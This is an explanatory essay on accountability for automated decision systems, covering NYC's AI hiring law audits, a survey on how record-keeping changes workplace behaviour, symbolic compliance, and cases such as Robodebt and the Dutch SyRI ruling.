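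Few employers have published the audit reports or notices to applicants that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, or about 5%, and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't check. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

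In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's employer guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's enforcement agency had found one.

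According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The law therefore gives the agency the least information about the employers most likely to be breaking it. An employer with a bad ratio may also risk a fine of at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones rather than publish evidence that applicants could use in court. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

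### How record-keeping can weaken accountability

Even organisations that keep records may change their behaviour in ways that make the records less useful. Philip Agre observed in 1993 that a computer can't track work until people reorganise it into steps that the computer can record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to argue that demands for accountability also lead people to reorganise their work into recordable steps. For example, if an auditor counts how many files a reviewer opens, the reviewer may start opening every file for just a second.

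The researchers looked for such effects by surveying 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, recruiting them through the online platform Prolific. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some colleagues had become more careful, for instance. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people altering large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

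On balance, these answers favour keeping records, but they are weak evidence either way, because respondents were describing their own workplaces and nobody checked what they said. Many of the records had little to do with outside accountability. Only 31% of respondents said their organisation kept them to comply with laws or regulations, while 47% said it used them to monitor or improve staff performance. A reviewer who expects her manager to use the log against her has a reason to make it look good, even if doing so doesn't improve her decisions.

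Organisations can also satisfy a rule only on paper. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers responded to civil rights law by creating policies and grievance procedures that looked like compliance, and that courts came to accept these as evidence of fairness even where discrimination continued. The same may be happening with software. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) records a discussion in which participants said that many organisations practise "symbolic compliance", meaning that what they do doesn't match their public claims or audit reports. This was the opinion of people who work in the field, and the workshop did not measure how common the practice is.

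An impact assessment could become a symbol of this kind if, for example, a minister answered criticism of a system by saying it had passed its assessment.

### What later investigators did with the records

The best reply to this criticism is that investigators can use a record years later, even against the wishes of the organisation that made it. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with the law, but their warning did not stop Robodebt. The royal commission later found their advice, so officials could not say that nobody had seen the problem. The evidence the commission gathered also helped the victims win more compensation.

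Impact assessments can also matter in court. In the 2020 case about facial recognition in South Wales, the judges found the police force's data protection impact assessment legally inadequate. The force had also deleted the images of people whom the software did not match, to protect their privacy. Chappidi and colleagues note that this made it harder to check whether the software was fair.

This reply is a stronger argument for keeping records than for publishing summaries of them. The Robodebt advice was an internal document, and the government would be very unlikely to have put it in a public register. The commission obtained the advice because it could compel officials to produce their files.

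### What gives these instruments force

A register or assessment should name an official who has the authority to change or suspend the system. Canada's register lists the department and the developer, which is too vague for someone who wants an answer. An official without that authority will become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system she can't fix.

Organisations should also publish how often staff override a system and how often appeals reverse its decisions, along with the number of cases. They should investigate a high reversal rate, such as the 59% of reviewed aged care decisions that an Australian department changed, although reversal rates don't measure a system's overall accuracy. Publishing the rates could tempt an agency to reject good appeals to keep them low, so an outside auditor should make fresh decisions on a random sample of cases, including some that nobody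 appealed.

An outside body also needs the power to stop an organisation from using a system. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from several public bodies and identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government had refused to reveal how the risk model worked, so nobody outside the government could check it. The government then stopped using SyRI.

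Campaigners had to sue to get that result, and a regulator with the same power could act sooner. But it might hesitate to switch off software that also pays people's benefits. It would be more likely to act if it could issue a narrower order, such as one that bars an agency from refusing or reducing a payment based on a score but lets approvals continue.
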